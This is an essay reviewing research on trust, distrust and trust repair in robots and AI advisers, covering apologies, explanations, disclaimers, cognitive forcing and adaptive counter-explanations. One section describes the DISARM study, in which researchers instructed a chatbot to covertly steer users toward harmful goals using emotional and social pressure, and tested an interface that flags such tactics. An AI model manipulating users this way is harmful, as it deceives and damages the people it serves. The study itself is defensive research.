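Results from later experiments with robots and chatbots are also mixed. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies that accept blame can restore trust better than denials, and denying a fault is sometimes worse than attempting no repair at all. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites a finding by Kim and Song that human-like agents repair trust better by taking the blame, and machine-like agents by blaming outside causes. People may expect human-like agents to show remorse and machine-like ones to report what went wrong.

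An apology can also repair one part of trust more fully than another. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust before and after a robot's scripted failure, and again after it apologised. People's opinion of the robot's communication recovered strongly, but their opinion of its competence only partly. Both are parts of trust, though, and someone with no suspicion of the robot could give the same ratings if it apologised well but worked badly.

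### Explaining a failure

Knowing why an automated aid fails can help people judge what a failure means for their next decision. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they knew why it might err. Knowing the reason increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

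In Dzindolet and colleagues' research, the explanation raised trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) is therefore too favourable when it cites this research as showing that feedback about an aid's limits helps people avoid both overreliance and underreliance. Because Dzindolet and colleagues used "distrust" to mean low trust, we also can't tell from their results whether the explanation removed a suspicion or restored confidence.

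Robots that refuse a request are better for studying suspicion, because a refusal can look like unwillingness to help. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot failed to come when the player needed it, because it was helping someone else out of the building. Half of the players read only that it was busy, while the others read that it had to help someone evacuate first. The robot returned after 30 seconds and behaved the same way in both groups from then on.

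| Average trust (1 to 10) | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, while the group without an explanation regained about half of what it had lost. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust rose from one rating, *t*, to the next by about 0.20(1 − *t*) with an explanation and 0.10(1 − *t*) without one. Players seem to have learned about twice as fast from the robot's later help if they knew why it had refused.

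This result is the strongest hint that suspicion needs its own repair. An unexplained refusal may have left players doubting the robot's commitment, so that they gave less weight to its later help. Ratings of its integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team also rose in the group that received an explanation and fell in the group that did not. But Webb and colleagues inferred these doubts from items on a trust questionnaire and did not measure distrust separately.

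The other results from that questionnaire were less encouraging. Overall trust fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and by 6.4 without it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the fall without an explanation was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size. Each group had only 19 people, so a larger study is needed to test whether the explanation helps.

### When AI corrects an expert

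Kim, Daneshi and colleagues tested whether an AI system can earn trust by catching someone else's mistake. Their 157 participants played students getting help with a course schedule. In some versions, the human adviser overlooked an invalid course. The adviser then caught the mistake by checking a rule book, or an AI assistant caught it, either at the adviser's request or while automatically monitoring the conversation. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

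The overlooked course still reduced trust in the adviser. Without AI, average trust was 84.6 out of 100 when the adviser made no mistake and 63.9 when there was one. When the adviser asked the AI to check, it was 83.3 and 67.3. Trust fell less with AI, but the difference between the versions was not significant and could easily be chance. Trust in the AI assistant did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake.

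People may expect a checking tool to work, just as shoppers expect links to work. The AI was also right every time, and participants didn't see how it reached its answer, so they had little to judge it by. A single correction is also not much evidence if successes build trust as slowly as Yang and colleagues found.

Although the adviser had only been careless, people rated the adviser lower on integrity and benevolence as well as expertise. Expertise ratings fell the most, but an apology that addresses only competence or only integrity may still miss some of the damage.

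These ratings could not measure distrust separately from trust. People judged the adviser's qualities by marking a point between opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest", or "competent" and "incompetent". This format puts trust and distrust on a single dimension, since nobody can mark both ends. The other trust scales contained no distrust items.

### Repeated failures and visible improvement

Repair messages become less effective when failures continue. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective repairs for robots, but that promises can backfire after repeated failures. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that a broken promise lowers trust more than a simpler repair would have. A promise to do better gives people a second expectation that the robot can fail to meet.

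Real improvement seems to repair trust better than apologies, denials, explanations or promises. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), which studies chatbots that correct themselves, cites research in which none of those four fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after repeated violations. In another study it cites, people who saw that a system had actually improved trusted it more than they had at the start, and this extra trust is at least partly warranted.

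Suspicion may be harder to repair this way because sensible routes are weaker evidence of honesty than of competence. Suppose the driver thinks her app is equally likely to be good or faulty, and that a good app picks a sensible route on 95% of trips and a faulty one on 60%. Seven sensible routes in a row would make her 95% sure that the app is good. Suppose instead she thinks it equally likely that the app is honest or that the company takes money to divert drivers. If an honest app picks a sensible route on 95% of trips and a dishonest one on 90%, she would need 55 sensible routes in a row to be 95% sure that the app is honest.

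She revises a single belief in the same way in both cases, so a separate attitude of distrust is not needed to explain why she recovers more slowly from suspicion. But suspicion does need a different repair. More good routes would do little to reassure her, while an audit of the company's payments could show at once whether her suspicion is right.

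## Interventions that raise distrust, and what they do to reliance

If an audit shows that a navigation company takes money to divert drivers, its users have good reason to stay suspicious, and winning back their trust would not help them. Some researchers therefore think that designers should sometimes encourage distrust. This protects people only if it makes them more likely to reject wrong answers in particular, rather than all answers.

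### Healthy distrust

Peters and Visser recommend "healthy distrust", a critical attitude towards a system's outputs that doesn't stop people from using it. For example, a programmer might rely on her coding assistant but test every draft. They think the field's usual goal, "appropriate trust", is ambiguous because a user who rightly doesn't trust an answer may only lack confidence in it or may suspect that it is wrong. Suspicion gives her a stronger reason to look for the mistake. They also cite experiments in which suspicion made people more creative, and one in which trusting people accepted more misinformation.

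Peters and Visser also argue that the benefit of a tool that helps people spot a chatbot's mistakes might not show up in a trust score. The tool might lower trust because people notice more mistakes, but also raise it because they can check an answer before using it. These effects could cancel out, like the pedestrian's mixed reactions to a vehicle's display of uncertainty.

Calibrated trust seems to cover most of this. A person whose trust matches a system's performance trusts it less where it performs badly, so she already has a reason to check its answers there. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, point out that two people can have equally high trust, one because she knows what the system can do and the other because she has never thought about it. They suggest that a distrust score might tell the two apart, since only the first would be wary. But asking both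 people a few questions about where the system fails would show the difference more directly.

Calibrated trust is harder to apply to the insurance example in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "healthy distrust" to cover how an organisation uses a system as well as the system's outputs. In the example, a health insurer uses AI to estimate customers' risk of illness and raises some premiums as a result. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer can reasonably distrust it, because the insurer profits from overestimating her risk or because she thinks no machine should make such decisions.

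Lee and See define trust in relation to a person's own goals, and a score that serves the insurer may not help her reach hers. Her low trust is therefore well calibrated by their definition, though matching trust only to accuracy would miss her complaint. On Lee and See's definition, "healthy distrust" is mainly a reminder that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters.

Her distrust may not protect her, since she can't choose whether the insurer uses the score. Paaßen and colleagues borrow Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take through their own decisions, and dangers, which come from outside. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system takes a risk, while her patients face a danger. Paaßen and colleagues concede that many people lack the knowledge to distrust a system well or the power to act on their distrust, and that healthy distrust could delay useful systems. They also note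 that anyone who distrusts one thing has to trust something else, as when a doctor who rejects an AI diagnosis has to trust her own experience.

### The cost of blanket suspicion

A warning about every answer makes people reject right answers as well as wrong ones, as it did for the chatbot user. Whether this helps them depends on how accurate they are on their own. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a warning cuts acceptance of both right and wrong answers from 90% to 70%. People then reject 4 more wrong answers and 16 more right ones. If they are right 60% of the time on their own, they correct 2.4 of the 4 wrong answers but replace 6.4 of the 16 right ones with wrong ones, so they end up with 4 fewer correct answers. If they are right 95% of the time, they end up with 3 more.

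If people's own accuracy is the same whether the aid is right or wrong, then

change in correct answers per 100 = 100 × cut in acceptance × (own accuracy − aid's accuracy)

Blanket suspicion therefore helps only people who are more accurate than the aid, and they would do even better to ignore it altogether.

A warning could still be worthwhile for less accurate people if some mistakes matter more than others. For those who are right 60% of the time, each mistake the warning prevents would have to be at least 2.7 times as harmful as each mistake it causes. The warning would also help them if it reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by at least 2.7 times as much as their acceptance of right ones.

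Paaßen and colleagues cite the psychologist Mayo, who says a distrustful mindset makes people more alert to misinformation but also more likely to reject what is true. She recommends pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. But this helps only people who know something about the subject, and many people turn to AI because they lack that knowledge.

### Telling people to be sceptical

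Peters and Scharlau tested whether a warning helps people catch an AI system's errors. They recruited 61 people to take part in a laboratory and 70 to take part online. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone, then repeated it on another day with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The three best performers in the second session won a bonus.

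Before the second session, half the participants read that the system was very good but made some errors, and that they should use its advice. The others also read that people can often sense such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system.

The researchers measured performance with *d′*, a statistic that shows how well someone tells two categories apart, regardless of any general preference for one answer. For the pictures, it can be written as

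*d′* = *z*(share of fake pictures called fake) − *z*(share of real pictures called fake)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. For someone with no preference for either answer, a *d′* of 2.0 means being right 84% of the time.

| Change in *d′* compared with working alone | Neutral instruction | Told to be sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
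| Right advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical instruction slightly reduced the benefit of right advice, a difference unlikely to be chance. It may also have reduced the harm from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be chance. Suspicion of all advice, right or wrong, would produce roughly this pattern. But both effects are tiny, and people in the two groups accepted the advice about equally often. Only one of the four versions of the experiment, the laboratory version with shapes, favoured the sceptical instruction.

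The instruction also made no overall difference to how much people said they trusted or distrusted the advice. One warning at the start may therefore not make people more distrustful, and the experiment can't show whether more distrust would have helped them.

Actual errors changed people's attitudes more than the instruction did. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60%, 45% and 90% again. After the worst stretch, people reported less trust and more distrust (the paper's abstract reverses this), and neither score recovered when the advice improved. Their performance did recover. In both groups, *d′* was 2.0 before the bad stretch, 1.3 or 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards, so people still benefited from the advice even though they said they trusted it less.

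People who reported more distrust gained less from right advice, lost less from wrong advice and performed better overall. Skill rather than distrust could explain these results, because someone who is good at telling real pictures from fakes notices more of the system's errors and needs less help.

### Disclaimers and fuller warnings

Peters and Scharlau cite two experiments with conflicting results on chatbot disclaimers, which resemble their own instruction. Metzger and colleagues found that a disclaimer before the conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. Bo and colleagues found that disclaimers reduced overreliance when they stayed on the screen throughout. The timing of the disclaimers could explain the difference, but comparing two separate studies can't establish that.

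Fuller warnings are a form of what de Visser and colleagues call "trust dampening", which they recommend for people who expect too much of a robot teammate. According to Peters and Visser, the methods de Visser and colleagues suggest include examples of failures, a record of past performance, information about the system's limits, and alarms that show how likely an error is. An alarm can make people suspicious of a particular answer, but the other methods describe the system as a whole, so people still have to work out which answers to doubt.

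*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* tested warnings that described the risks of chatbots in general. Of 500 people, 116 saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards about these risks, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Everyone then looked at the same five prewritten health conversations.

On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.13 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Trust fell further when the cards described risks specific to health. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot for health questions. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with only the disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people wrote that they would be more careful, but few said what they would check or how.

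The cards' effects seemed to depend on how much people knew about AI. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, people who scored lowest on a two-question AI quiz trusted chatbots the most. The cards lowered trust most among the lowest scorers, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Only people who did well on the quiz became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. These analyses were exploratory, but they fit Mayo's point that a warning helps people who know enough to act on it.

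The experiment can't show whether the cards would prevent mistakes, because the researchers did not measure distrust or observe reliance, and the conversations did not include a known mix of right and wrong answers. Because everyone else saw the one-line disclaimer, the experiment also can't show whether the disclaimer has any effect.

### Exposing manipulation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warnings about particular chatbot replies. In their study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice, not knowing that the researchers had instructed it to steer them towards a harmful goal. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

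Of these people, 250 used an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden goal it might serve.

| Average result | Ordinary chat | DISARM |
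|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief towards the chatbot's goal (on a scale from 0 to 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Belief that its advice was biased (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

DISARM reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. Some of the remaining shift may come from the replies people read before the first warning. Many people did not argue with the chatbot even after the warning, and about 40% of their messages showed no resistance.

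People's opinion of the chatbot's intentions and ethics fell by about 0.85 standard deviations, while their opinion of its capability and their plans to act on its advice each fell by 0.52. This fits Sitkin and Roth's idea that distrust concerns motives more than skill. But Smith and colleagues did not measure distrust separately or test whether these effects differed in size.

Suspicion did little harm in this experiment because the chatbot worked against everyone who used it. In terms of the formula above, its advice was worse than most people's own judgement. No group used DISARM with an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much good advice people would reject because of a false alarm.

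False alarms could be common in practice. DISARM chose which replies to label using the tactics the manipulative chatbot had to plan before writing each one, and a real manipulator wouldn't share its plans. When Smith and colleagues asked two people to label 100 replies, the two agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The experiment also had no group that saw the initial warning without the labels, so the warning may have caused most of the effect.

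### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to have people answer a question themselves before they see the advice. Researchers call such measures "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt quick acceptance and push people to think. These measures don't require telling people to distrust anything.

Someone who has already answered can at least see when the aid disagrees with her. Suppose the questions have two options, the aid is right 80% of the time, she is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will disagree in 44, with the aid right in 32 and her right in 12. Those 12 are the only ones of the aid's 20 mistakes that she can notice by comparing answers, because she makes the same mistake in the other 8. Since the aid is right in 73% of their disagreements, she needs another clue to benefit from them, such as how sure she is of her answer.

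Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, cite work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* adds that the effects vary between tasks and between users. Srinivasan and Thomason's own experiments can't show whether one form of cognitive forcing, having people answer before they see the system's advice, helps, because all their participants answered first. But the experiments do show that answering first isn't always enough. When doctors' first diagnosis differed from the system's, they still accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if they trusted it highly, compared with 8% if they trusted it less.

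### Adjusting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason's main idea was that a system should encourage doubt only in people who trust it too much. They tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing fictional patients. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI system that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version. After each problem, people learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

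If someone's trust fell below 5, the system gave reasons for its next answer. If it rose above 8, the system gave a "counter-explanation", a reason why its answer might be wrong. For example, it might recommend one diagnosis but mention another that could also fit the symptoms.

When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and version. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Srinivasan and Thomason also added the rates of overreliance and underreliance, and the counter-explanations reduced this total by 19% to 36%. In at least one setting, the total must have fallen by more than overreliance did, so people there rejected fewer right answers as well as more wrong ones, which a general increase in suspicion could not explain.

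The counter-explanations probably worked because they gave people something to check in the case at hand. They helped less when the system showed them every time. With the overconfident system, people who saw them every time did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw any, perhaps because they had stopped reading the explanations closely.

Part of the benefit may also come from slowing people down. In a separate test with science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait 10 seconds before giving their final answer. This reduced overreliance without giving them any new information. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

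These results come from groups of only 20 or 30 people. The main comparisons also cover only the moments when trust was high or low, and because the explanations could change trust, those moments may involve different people in each group. In practice, the system also needs a measure of the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately enough from people's behaviour, so users of a real system might have to keep reporting it.

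### Does distrust predict reliance beyond trust?

Of the experiments described in detail here, only Peters and Scharlau's measured distrust itself. This is typical of the field. Peters and Scharlau cite a review by Mehrotra and colleagues, which found that only 14% of studies on appropriate trust considered distrust. Visser and colleagues surveyed research on how AI systems and their explanations affect trust, and recorded how each study measured trust and the effects it found.

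They also point out that researchers can ask about trust in a single decision, in one type of system or in AI generally, and can ask before, during or after use. These choices affect how well the answers predict reliance. For example, a single distrust rating at the end of a session may show which users were suspicious, but not which of the system's answers they doubted.

Trust alone is a strong predictor of reliance. In Srinivasan and Thomason's first study, the correlation between people's trust and how often they switched to the system's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. The correlations are this high partly because they were calculated from averages at each level of trust, and individual decisions vary much more. Higher trust went with more overreliance and less underreliance, so it predicted how often people would follow the system but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.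 A distrust score would be most useful if it predicted who can tell the difference.

A correlation between distrust and reliance isn't enough to show that distrust adds anything, because people with high distrust usually have low trust as well. If *r*(T) and *r*(D) are the correlations of trust and distrust with reliance, and *r*(TD) is their correlation with each other, the extra share of variation that distrust explains is

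[*r*(D) − *r*(T) × *r*(TD)]² / [1 − *r*(TD)²]

In McKnight and Choudhury's study of a legal advice website, trust explained 40% of the variation in students' willingness to follow the advice, and distrust added only about 2 percentage points. For willingness to use the site, trust explained 42% and distrust added about 7 points.

Even these gains don't show that distrust is a separate attitude. A distrust score could improve a prediction because it is a second imperfect measure of trust, just as weighing a parcel twice on an unreliable scale gives a better estimate than weighing it once. These students also only stated their intentions, as did the shoppers in Hong Kong whose distrust was a better predictor of their intention to buy than their trust was.

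The evidence from actual behaviour is thinner. Peters and Scharlau found that people with more trust accepted more advice and people with more distrust accepted less, but they did not test whether distrust added anything to trust. They measured each attitude with one question, and suggest that some people may have answered one by reversing their answer to the other. Their study was also rather small for testing what distrust adds. If distrust added as little as it did for following legal advice, a study would need about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

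*Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) looked for signs of vigilance without relying on self-reports. In its main experiment, 51 people saw pairs of shapes with AI classifications, and the researchers estimated how quickly they took in visual information. Participants took it in more slowly when both classifications were wrong than when both were right, so the errors affected them in some way. But there was no sign that this helped them judge the classifications.

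Researchers could test this directly by asking people about their trust and distrust shortly before each decision, then recording whether they accepted, rejected or checked the answer. Srinivasan and Thomason already did most of this for trust, so a similar experiment could add questions about distrust and a button for checking the answer.
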